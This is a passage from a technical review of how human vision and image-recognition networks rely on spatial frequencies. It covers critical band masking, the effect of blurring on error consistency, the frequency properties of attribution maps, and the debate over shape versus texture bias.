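Because neighbouring bands are one octave apart, this width is in octaves. The centre frequency is $1.75 \times 2^{\mu}$ cycles per image.

For the averaged human data, Subramanian and colleagues report $A = 4.00$, $\mu = 4.50$ and $\sigma = 0.42$, which gives a channel centred at 39.6 cycles per image and 1.00 octave wide. The networks' channel widths ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches that exchange information, to 5.98, for a network with adversarial training. Both transformers and convolutional networks had channels more than twice as wide as the human one, with centres at broadly similar frequencies. As a result, low- and high-frequency noise that people could tolerate impaired the networks.

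The exact limits of the network range are uncertain. The supplement's list of fits implies a channel width of about 3.5 octaves for the transformer reported at 2.30, and about 2.3 octaves for a different network. It also contains some fits wider than 5.98 octaves. In every version, the narrowest network channel is still more than twice as wide as 1.00 octave.

### How firm is the one-octave figure?

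The human value of 1.00 is less precise than it looks. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each participant separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54. The published network widths are 1.6 to 4.2 times that average.

The noise bands are themselves an octave wide, which limits what the experiment can resolve. The fitted human curve has a value of about 2 in the bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image and almost 0 in the other five. Two non-zero values aren't enough to determine both the height and the width of a curve. With $A = 4$, the curve is at half height at those two bands, which are one octave apart, so its width is 1.00 octave. A curve with $A = 3$ and a width of 1.3 octaves also passes through 2 at both bands and stays below 0.1 in the rest. The peak of 39.6 cycles per image lies on the border between the two bands, so a channel much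 narrower than an octave could have affected the results in both, as could one wide enough to fill both.

The calculated width also depends on how much noise an observer can tolerate overall. For example, two hypothetical observers would have different calculated widths if the second's threshold were a quarter of the first's in every band.

| Band (cycles per image) | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
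| First observer's threshold | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second observer's threshold | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both observers favour the middle frequencies to the same degree. The first has the same scores as people, so its width is 1.00 octave, but a fit to the second's scores gives a width of about 2.7 octaves. The experiment records every threshold above 0.16 as 0, which hides how gradually a tolerant observer's sensitivity declines.

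This effect may account for part of the difference between people and networks. The fitted curve for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gives a threshold of about 0.03 at 28 and 56 cycles per image, compared with 0.08 for people. At 14 cycles per image, the network's threshold was about 0.06, whereas people could still recognise most pictures with noise of 0.16. The network is clearly more vulnerable than people to noise outside the human band, but the reason could be broader tuning or a lower tolerance of noise in general.

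Viewing distance was also uncontrolled. This doesn't directly affect the width in octaves, but it makes the human channel's position relative to a network's uncertain.

A more basic limitation is that removing frequencies from an image gives different results in people from adding noise at those frequencies, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge. Adding noise shows at which frequencies interference disrupts recognition under the test conditions. Filtering shows which frequencies are sufficient for recognition, but these need not be the ones people normally use, as with blurred letters. A comparison between people and a network has to use the same method for both.

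### Later tests of the channel

A later brain-imaging experiment controlled viewing conditions better. In the preprint *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) showed noisy photographs to 10 people in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve activity. They followed the response from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the ventral temporal cortex, a later area that responds to particular kinds of objects. They then used a classifier to identify the photograph from the brain response, and measured which noise bands reduced the classifier's accuracy.

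Noise disrupted this identification over a band about two octaves wide in every area. The brain's response to noise alone covered about two octaves in V1 but about five in the ventral temporal cortex. A system can thus respond to a wide range of frequencies while noise disrupts recognition in only a narrow part of that range. The same could be true of a network, so its response to gratings alone may not show which frequencies it uses for recognition.

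The band that disrupted identification was centred on 19 cycles per image, about half the 39.6 of the earlier behavioural fit. The pictures spanned 10.6 degrees, calculated from the screen's dimensions, so 19 cycles per image is 1.8 cycles per degree. A difference in picture size is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. By the two-thirds rule for letters, the online pictures would have had to be about nine times as wide, or roughly 95 degrees, to raise the preferred frequency from 19 to 39.6 cycles per image. The task may matter more, since the people in the scanner were watching for colour changes in a central dot and did not have to recognise anything. The preprint also revises the width of the behavioural channel to 1.5 octaves.

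Estimates for networks vary too. The conference abstract *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) reports bands averaging around two octaves for 18 networks tested on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. This is below the lowest value in the earlier study and close to the revised human figure, although the tasks differed. For ideal observers on the same task, noise did the most harm at the lowest frequencies and steadily less as frequency rose. This result counts against explaining a wide network channel as a sign that networks exploit all the useful information in a photograph. The networks' efficiency was about 0.00007, so they needed some 14,000 times as much signal energy as an ideal observer.

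Another objection concerns the choice of networks. *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* (Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) reports that many newer models recognise objects in frequency-band noise better than people do. The paper attributes this to large and varied data sets, training on images together with text, and the size of the models. Its abstract gives no accuracies or channel widths, so the finding doesn't refute the claim that network channels are wider, but it does challenge the view that a network must resemble people to cope with such noise. The finding also creates a problem for the measurement, because a model that tolerates the strongest noise in most bands scores 0 there, and its channel may look narrow for that reason alone.

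### Channel width, shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues asked whether channel width is related to two other ways networks differ from people. One is shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests a different category. People have a very strong shape bias, while many convolutional networks rely more on texture. Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias, and width alone accounted for 29 percent of the variation in shape bias between networks. Width, centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51 percent. Because the networks also differed in their design and training data, the correlation doesn't show that a narrow channel produces a shape bias.

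The other difference is vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly, often imperceptibly to people, to make a network misclassify it. In adversarial training, a network learns from such images so that later attacks are less likely to succeed. Subramanian and colleagues compared up to ten copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of this training. Copies with stronger training were more accurate under attack and had wider channels, which is good evidence that adversarial training widens the channel. Adversarial training can therefore make a network's use of spatial frequency less human-like, even though it makes the network's resistance to attacks more human-like.

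For these networks, the three properties of the channel together accounted for 66 percent of the variation in accuracy under attack. With only ten networks, though, three unrelated properties would account for a third of the variation on average by chance. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weaker, more common attack, the correlation with channel width was no longer significant. They attribute this to the attack, which even lightly trained networks could withstand.

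Adversarial training widens a network's channel, but Subramanian and colleagues proposed that narrowing the channel to match the human one might make a network more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks trained so that their internal activity would resemble recordings from the human visual cortex, which made them harder to fool. To estimate which frequencies a network relied on, they examined successful attacks on it, because an attack that can change an image only slightly should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Across these networks and several controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on 28 to 56 cycles per image, the band they call the human channel.

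Shao and colleagues then directly changed which frequencies the networks relied on. In 30 or 50 percent of the training images, they kept the chosen band intact and scrambled the phase of all other frequencies. Phase is the position of each grating's light and dark bars, and scrambling it destroys recognisable structure without changing the strength of the gratings. Networks trained this way to rely on the human channel were no more robust, and some were less so. A bias towards low frequencies helped a little, but much less than expected from the large change in reliance. Despite the near-perfect correlation, reliance on particular frequencies evidently does not simply determine robustness, and greater reliance on the human band may be a by-product of whatever made the brain-guided networks robust.

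### What happens when the input is blurred?

Wolff and colleagues tested how removing fine detail from the input changes a network's behaviour. They blurred the test images given to already trained networks and compared the networks' answers with human responses from *model-vs-human*, a benchmark covering 17 experiments with distorted or unusual images. In those experiments, participants saw each image without the added blur for 200 milliseconds, at a size of 3 degrees of visual angle, and had to assign it to one of 16 categories.

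The main measure is error consistency, which indicates whether a person and a network make mistakes on the same images. It corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each is right on 80 percent of the images. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, then $\kappa = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375$.

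The largest improvement that Wolff and colleagues describe in detail was in a version of OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and language together that classifies an image by comparing it with written labels.

| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
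| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring raised the shape bias to the human level and closed more than half of the gap in error consistency. Almost all the other networks that Wolff and colleagues tested also improved. For most of them, as for OpenCLIP, error consistency peaked at a moderate blur and fell with more blur, while shape bias kept increasing. In the example with 80 percent accuracy, a rise in error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37 means three more agreements per 100 images.

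The best blur replaced each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. This blur has no sharp cut-off. In an image 224 pixels wide, it multiplies the contrast of a grating with $n$ cycles per image by $e^{-2\pi^2(2.5\,n/224)^2}$. It halves the contrast at about 17 cycles per image, or 5.6 cycles per degree in this benchmark. At 28 cycles per image, 15 percent of the contrast remains, and at 56, less than a tenth of a percent remains.

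The network therefore agreed best with people when the blur had removed most of the band that people use, as measured by critical band masking. Differences between the experiments may explain this apparent contradiction. People had unlimited time in the masking experiment but 200 milliseconds in the benchmark, and short presentations shift human sensitivity towards lower frequencies. Masking and filtering also give different results in people. The conflict is smaller if the human channel is centred on 19 cycles per image, as in the brain-imaging experiment, because the blur leaves about 41 percent of the contrast there. Whatever the explanation, we can't assume that people rely on the frequencies that make a network's errors most human-like.

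Part of the improvement may come from lower accuracy. High error consistency requires the network and the person to have similar accuracy, because a network that is almost always right can't share many of a person's mistakes. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average, and Wolff and colleagues observe that OpenCLIP models generally reached their highest error consistency near that point. But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because filters that removed low frequencies also reduced accuracy but left error consistency low.

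Wolff and colleagues propose that blurring works because it approximates the human CSF for images shown for 200 milliseconds. When they filtered the images with that CSF, error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur. The direct comparison of the curves is less persuasive. The fit was best at a blur of about 2.5 pixels, but the error varied only from roughly 0.46 to 0.51 across blurs from 0 to 5 pixels. Using the CSF as a filter also assumes that thresholds determine how strongly people perceive clearly visible patterns, an assumption that contrast constancy contradicts. A simpler explanation is that people at a brief glance, like the network with blurred images, make little use of fine detail.

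Wolff and colleagues also used an optimisation procedure to design a filter. This filter again passed mainly low frequencies and reached an error consistency of 0.38. They used all the images both to design the filter and to test it, so 0.38 estimates the best possible result and may not carry over to new images. They had likewise chosen the 2.5-pixel blur by its score on the benchmark.

### Frequency curves describe the model, without a map

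None of these experiments needs an attribution map. Researchers measure a frequency channel by changing the input and recording how often the network's answers are right. The result describes the model's behaviour, so it is useful even to someone who distrusts every attribution method. The contrast tests of Cai and colleagues measure behaviour less directly, since they compare an encoder's output values without testing recognition.

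A channel is also an average over many images and contains no information about location within them. The human and network curves in the masking experiment each summarise 1,100 photographs in seven thresholds. Two networks could have identical curves even if one recognises cars by their wheels and the other by their windows, as long as both parts supply detail at the same frequencies. A network with a broad channel may also depend on coarse structure in one photograph and on fine texture in the next.

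## Can an attribution map show which frequencies, shapes or textures a model uses?

An attribution map is an image, so it has its own spatial frequencies. A grainy map has a lot of power at high frequencies, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on fine detail, because the graininess depends on both the attribution method and the model.

### One model, five maps

A model simple enough to understand completely shows how different the two can be. Suppose an image is a single line of 224 pixels, numbered from $u = 0$ to 223. Pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so lighter pixels are positive and darker ones negative. A linear model computes the score

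$$S(x) = \sum_u w_u x_u, \qquad w_u = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 28\,u}{224}\right)$$

The weights form a wave with 28 cycles, each eight pixels long. The model uses only this frequency, since a wave with any other whole number of cycles gives a score of 0. If the input is the same wave with contrast $a$, then $x_u = a\,w_u$.

| Procedure | Value at pixel $u$ | Cycles in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its sign | $w_u$ | 28 |
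| Gradient, absolute value | $\lvert w_u \rvert$ | 56 |
| Input times gradient | $a\,w_u^2$ | 56 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | $a\,w_u^2$ | 56 |
| Occlusion, 16-pixel patches | $8a$ | none |

Taking the absolute value or the square makes the negative half of each cycle positive, so the map repeats twice as often as the wave. A 16-pixel patch covers two whole cycles, over which $w_u^2$ averages ½. Covering the patch with mid-grey therefore lowers the score by 16 × $a$/2 = 8$a$ wherever the patch is, so the occlusion map is flat even though the model depends entirely on a pattern of eight-pixel cycles.

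These maps are all correct, but they show different effects. The gradient shows the effect of slightly changing one pixel, and occlusion shows the effect of removing a whole patch. Only the signed gradient has the same frequency as the pattern the model uses, but many programs discard the sign before displaying the map.

### Why gradient maps are grainy

The gradients of real networks are much more irregular than this. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) explain the irregularity by plotting the score against the brightness of a single pixel and treating the curve as a sum of slow and fast waves. A wave of amplitude $A$ with $\omega$ cycles per unit of brightness has a maximum slope of $2\pi\omega A$. Taking the gradient therefore scales each wave in proportion to its frequency, so a small but rapid fluctuation in the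 score can dominate the map.

Adding noise has the opposite effect. In SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies, the rising and falling slopes cancel where the score fluctuates rapidly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the maximum slope becomes

$$2\pi\omega A\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

This is small for very slow and very fast waves and largest at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$. The gradient and the noise together therefore pass a band of frequencies, and doubling the noise halves the band's centre frequency.

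The choice of noise level can change which pixel appears more important. For example, suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a model's score includes two sine waves. One varies with the brightness of pixel A and has an amplitude of 1 and one cycle over that range. The other varies with the brightness of pixel B and has an amplitude of 0.5 and four cycles. Where both waves are steepest, the slopes are 6.3 for A and 12.6 for B, so the plain gradient ranks B higher. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the low end of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended, reduces the slopes to 5.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher.

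Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a map made at one noise level covers only one frequency band, and they propose averaging maps over many levels. They also derive a similar filter for methods that average the squared gradient, but that derivation is less convincing because squares are never negative and so can't cancel each other out.

In this account, frequency refers to variation as a pixel's brightness changes, not variation across the image. For example, the linear model's gradient map above has 28 cycles across the image, but adding noise to the image would leave the map unchanged because the model's score changes linearly with each pixel's brightness.

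*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) connects the two kinds of frequency. It argues that when neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they tend to in photographs, a network whose score changes sharply with brightness also has a gradient map with more power at the highest spatial frequencies. The proof relies on an idealised theory of neural networks and applies only to those highest frequencies.

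Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their ReLUs. Some used ordinary ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of 0, and others used softened versions whose slope changes gradually. They summarised each gradient map by its expected frequency, the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their power. In a small convolutional network, the expected frequency fell from 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs to 0.202 with softened ones, in the paper's units. The attribution method was the same in both cases, so at least some of the graininess in the maps comes from the network.

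### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, regard much of the graininess as contamination and remove it with a filter called FORGrad. They first compared the spatial-frequency spectra of maps from different attribution methods. For each map, they computed the strength of every frequency, averaged over all orientations. They then averaged these curves over 1,000 images to get what they call the method's Fourier signature.

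Maps from methods that follow the gradient back to the pixels had more high-frequency power than maps from methods that only alter the image and record the output. Maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient in a late layer, were in between. Part of this difference is inevitable, because a method that hides large patches can't produce a fine map, whatever the model uses.

Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the high-frequency power to max-pooling, an operation that shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. When the gradient passes back through this operation, all of it goes to the position of that value and the other positions get 0, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which shares the gradient among all positions in the block, reduced the high-frequency power. Striding, in which a filter skips positions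 as it moves across the image, also contributed.

FORGrad removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. For each pair of network and method, Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 images, chose the one with the best average score, and tested it on 1,280 other images. In one example with input times gradient, the best cut-off was 10. The paper labels cut-offs in cycles per image but uses 224 for no filtering, which is twice the highest frequency that a 224-pixel image can hold. A cut-off of 10 may therefore be 5 cycles per image.

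The score combines two procedures. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and averages the probability of the class along the way. A low average is good because it means the pixels ranked first mattered. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a high average is good. Muzellec and colleagues call insertion minus deletion "faithfulness", but it is only one way to estimate whether a map shows what the network used. They also report μFidelity, for which they blank out random sets of pixels and correlate the drop in the network's output with the total attribution of each set.

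| Method, on ResNet-50 | Insertion minus deletion, before → after | μFidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 |

Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score on the first measure above Grad-CAM's (0.31) and close to RISE's (0.41). RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image, took 626 seconds for 100 images, while filtered SmoothGrad took 48. Filtering changed the scores of VarGrad and SquareGrad, which average squared deviations and squares of noisy gradients respectively, by at most 0.01 from 0.36.

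The two measures give conflicting results on whether the maps improved. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in μFidelity, which they tested by scoring random maps that contained no information about the network. A smooth blob in a random place scored 0.14 on μFidelity, while the same values scattered over the image scored 0.31, not far below the score of a real gradient map. Insertion minus deletion was close to 0 for both random maps.

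This is good evidence against relying on μFidelity here, but it doesn't show that insertion minus deletion is unbiased between smooth and grainy maps. A smooth map that covers the object reveals a connected piece of it, which the network may recognise more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. A random blob usually misses the object, so the control wouldn't detect this advantage. FORGrad uses the cut-off that maximises the score, so any such bias would push the cut-off towards smoother maps.

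### Artefact or part of the model?

Muzellec and colleagues give two reasons to consider the high frequencies uninformative. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same rise in high frequencies from layer to layer as a trained one, so training can't be the cause. The filtered gradient also predicted the network's response to small changes in the image almost as well as the full gradient did, and far better than a scrambled gradient or a map of zeros.

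But max-pooling is part of the network, and its gradient is correct for very small changes, though misleading for somewhat larger ones. In a block with the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51, max-pooling passes on 0.52, so the second position gets the whole gradient and the others get none. A tiny change to the fourth value indeed has no effect on the output. If that value rises by 0.05, however, it becomes the largest and the output increases by 0.04.

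Striding raises a different problem. Suppose another linear model reads only the even-numbered pixels of the 224-pixel line, with weights that follow a wave of 2 cycles. A wave of 110 cycles has exactly the same values on those pixels, so the model responds identically to both waves. Its gradient map is an equal mixture of the two. The 110-cycle component accurately reflects the model's sensitivity, so noise at that frequency would change the score.

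In a typical photograph, however, contrast falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency. If the 110-cycle wave has 1/55 of the contrast of the 2-cycle wave, and both line up with the weights, it contributes under 2 percent of the score. A low-pass filter would remove half the gradient map's power but almost nothing that affected the score for this photograph. Filtering is therefore reasonable when explaining a network's answer to an ordinary picture, but a mistake when explaining why the network fails after someone adds fine noise.

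The softened-ReLU paper is more critical of smoothing. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that apparent noise in the gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information, and that a smoothed map describes a smoother substitute for the network. They estimate the loss of faithfulness by the change in expected frequency, which they call the explanation gap. SmoothGrad had a gap of 0.104 for their small ReLU network. The gap was only 0.005 for the network with softened ReLUs, whose gradient was already smooth.

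This gap is a poor measure of faithfulness in the general sense. The plain gradient has a gap of 0 by definition, although it can miss an input that has already had its full effect on the score. The gap also depends only on the map's overall spectrum, which may not change if all the attribution moves sideways from the dog to the sofa next to it. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it means that a map can be unfaithful because it marks the wrong place and still have a small gap.

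Filtering the picture directly tests whether a network needs fine detail in it, whereas filtering the map or measuring the map's spectrum does not. Krishnamachari and colleagues filtered the pictures given to a ResNet-50 trained on 25 ImageNet categories. Its accuracy fell from 84.6 percent on the original images to 77.2 percent when they kept only frequencies up to 37 cycles per image, and to 54.2 percent with a limit of 20. That network therefore depends on detail above 20 cycles per image. FORGrad's best map in the example, which was for a different network, contained nothing above 10. The two results would be compatible even for a single network, because a coarse map can correctly mark the region where a network finds fine detail.

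### Attributing the score to frequencies

The gradient can also provide an attribution for each frequency instead of each pixel. Write the image as a sum of gratings $g_k$, each with a strength $c_k$. A small increase in $c_k$ changes every pixel $i$ by an amount proportional to the value of the grating there, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\, g_{k,i}$$

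The right-hand side measures how much of the grating $g_k$ the signed gradient map contains. Krishnamachari and colleagues prove more generally that the Fourier transform of the gradient map is the gradient with respect to the Fourier transform of the image. The spectrum of a signed gradient map therefore measures how sensitive the model's output is to each frequency in the image, whereas the spectrum of an occlusion map has no such precise meaning.

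Their measure, Fourier sensitivity, starts from the gradient of the loss, the error that training reduces. It gives the share of the gradient's power at each frequency. If $F(u,v)$ is the Fourier transform of the gradient, with frequency 0 at the centre, and $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the centre, rounded to a whole number, then

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2}$$

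Averaging over 1,000 images gives the network's sensitivity. The formula correctly gives $P_{28} = 1$ and 0 for every other frequency when applied to the first linear model's score.

Most networks trained on ImageNet were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, were most sensitive to high frequencies, and networks trained on photographs of house numbers to low ones. Adversarial training concentrated the sensitivity at low frequencies. Using critical band masking, Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training widened the channel. However, they measured how much noise a network could tolerate, while $P_k$ measures only how sensitivity is divided among frequencies. A network could become less sensitive at every frequency without any change in $P_k$.

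Krishnamachari and colleagues checked the measure against the networks' behaviour. Single-frequency noise caused the most errors at roughly the frequencies predicted from the gradient. Low-pass filtering to 5 cycles per image reduced the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.9 to 18.6 percent. The same filtering reduced the accuracy of a network trained with a penalty on sensitivity to medium and high frequencies only from 87.1 to 78.3 percent. Changing the gradient's spectrum evidently changed which frequencies the network could use.

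Fourier sensitivity doesn't measure which frequencies the network used in a given photograph. For the model that reads every second pixel, it divides the power equally between 2 and 110 cycles, although the photograph contained almost nothing at 110. Estimating a frequency's contribution would require multiplying its gradient by its strength in the image, as input times gradient does for pixels. A frequency that extends across the whole image also has no location, so the sensitivity curve loses the location information that an ordinary map provides.

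### Keeping location and scale together

Wavelets are a compromise between pixels and gratings. A wavelet is a short wave that occupies a small part of the image, so its strength describes detail of a certain size at a certain place. A wavelet transform represents the image as a sum of wavelets of several sizes, and each step up in size halves the frequency. In a 224-pixel image, details 1 to 2 pixels wide correspond roughly to 56–112 cycles per image, those 2 to 4 pixels wide to 28–56, and those 4 to 8 pixels wide to 14–28.

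*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) introduces the wavelet scale attribution method, or WCAM. It masks parts of an image's wavelet transform, converts the result back into an image and runs the model on it. Repeating this with many masks shows which combinations of place and scale matter for the output. In a picture of a fox, the hind leg and an ear were important. The wavelet map also showed that the ear mattered at the scale of 2 to 4 pixels, which captured its shape. An ordinary attribution map couldn't provide this information.

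The scale is easiest to interpret when we know how much ground a pixel covers. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applied WCAM to a network that looks for rooftop solar panels in aerial images. In the images from Google, details of 1 to 2 pixels correspond to objects 0.1 to 0.2 metres across. In one example, a solar panel was important at three scales and a swimming pool only at 4 to 8 pixels. An ordinary map would mark both places without showing the difference in scale. Knowing this difference could help predict which detections will fail when haze or a different camera blurs the image.

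According to *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), the earlier methods CartoonX and ShearletX also searched for the important parts of an image among its wavelets or related waves. The paper recommends wavelets because they separate edges and textures by size and orientation, which it describes as closer to human perception. That resemblance is a reason to expect readable maps, but it doesn't show that a network divides images the same way.

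Wavelet maps are useful for comparisons with human vision because their units match those used in human experiments. The band of 28–56 cycles per image, where noise disrupted human recognition most in the online masking experiment, corresponds to a scale of 2 to 4 pixels. An experimenter could use the maps to investigate where in a photograph a network depends on detail outside that band. The comparison would still depend on the human viewers' distance from the image and on what the method substitutes for the wavelets it removes.

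### Reading frequencies from the maps of 150 models

A 2024 conference paper used ordinary attribution maps to compare the frequencies on which different models rely. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, computed gradient, integrated-gradients and SmoothGrad maps for over 150 models. They added up the energy $E(\omega)$ of each map at every spatial frequency and calculated the average frequency, weighted by energy:

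$$\Lambda = \frac{\sum_\omega \omega\, E(\omega)}{\sum_\omega E(\omega)}$$

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower $\Lambda$, and at equal accuracy, transformers tended to have lower $\Lambda$ than convolutional networks. Garity and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on low-frequency features.

$\Lambda$ measures how finely a map varies, not which frequencies the model uses, so it does not establish the conclusion. For the first linear model, the signed gradient gives $\Lambda = 28$ and input times gradient gives 56, although the model uses the image in the same way. Comparing models with a single attribution method avoids this problem, but the models' architectures still affect $\Lambda$. Max-pooling and striding make gradient maps grainier even in an untrained network, and many convolutional networks contain more of these operations than transformers do, which may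 partly explain the lower values for transformers.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Garity and colleagues tested the models' answers directly by swapping the phases of the gratings (the positions of their light and dark bars) between pairs of images. People usually recognise the image that supplied the phase, since phase determines where edges fall. More accurate models chose that image more often, but the best reached only about half of human performance. Models that did well in this test tended to classify objects by shape rather than texture. The abstract describes this as a link between shape and low-frequency features, but the plot shows a correlation between reliance on shape and performance on the phase test, not $\Lambda$.

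### How researchers measure shape bias

An object's shape and texture usually occur together in photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated them with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with the skin of an elephant as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 64 percent.

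Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks in the experiment had classified correctly. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. They then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. For people and networks alike, shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that matched either cue:

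$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

An observer who gives 30 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 50 other answers has a shape bias of 60 percent, as does one who gives 60 shape answers and 40 texture answers. The score excludes the many images in which an observer recognised neither cue.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
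| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The same network design can prefer shape to texture if it is trained on different images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all the training images in the style of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 percent. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that such training also shifts a network's Fourier sensitivity towards lower frequencies.

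Whether a feature is a shape or a texture does not determine its spatial frequency. A sharp outline contains high frequencies, and a coarse surface pattern, such as the folds in elephant skin, contains low ones. A network that relies on high frequencies could therefore be using either the precise contours of objects or a fine texture such as fur.

### Where is not what

An ordinary attribution map of the cat with elephant skin would probably highlight the animal. It would not show whether the network recognised the cat's outline or the elephant's skin, because both cues lie on the same pixels.

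Two hypothetical networks each give a striped cat a "cat" score of 10, but one uses the broad outline of its head and the other uses the fine stripes on its fur. A grey square over the head removes both cues, so both scores fall to 0 and the two occlusion maps are identical there. Blurring the head instead would remove the stripes but preserve the outline, so the first score would stay near 10 and the second would fall to about 0. To determine which cue a network uses, the experimenter has to change one and preserve the other.

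A finer map may offer some clues, because outlines lie at the edge of an object and texture fills its interior. But a bright line around the cat isn't strong evidence that the network used shape, because the surface also changes at the outline, and methods that multiply by pixel values can copy edges from the photograph into the map. Location is more informative when the cues are in different places. In many cue-conflict images, the texture also covers the background, so a map that marks the background suggests that the network used the texture there.

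### Is the texture bias real?

This spread of texture across the picture is also a reason to doubt the original result. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the background of the cue-conflict images with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture increased linearly with the amount of background texture. Enlarging the object, which adds textured area faster than outline, also increased the preference. The size of the texture bias therefore depends partly on how much texture the experimenter shows.

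Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may be based on colour or contour instead. They also point out that participants clicked on silhouette icons, which might have encouraged them to answer by shape. More fundamentally, they argue that a conflict between cues shows which one is more conspicuous, but a network may depend on the other in ordinary photographs.

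They therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The human participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of written names. To reduce texture, the researchers smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves strong edges. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, the form of an object's parts.

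A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 83 percent after the 3 × 3 shuffle, but only 28 percent after the 6 × 6 shuffle. After the 6 × 6 shuffle, people kept 76 percent, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 percent, and ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, kept 65 percent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Models trained on images and language together came closest to people.

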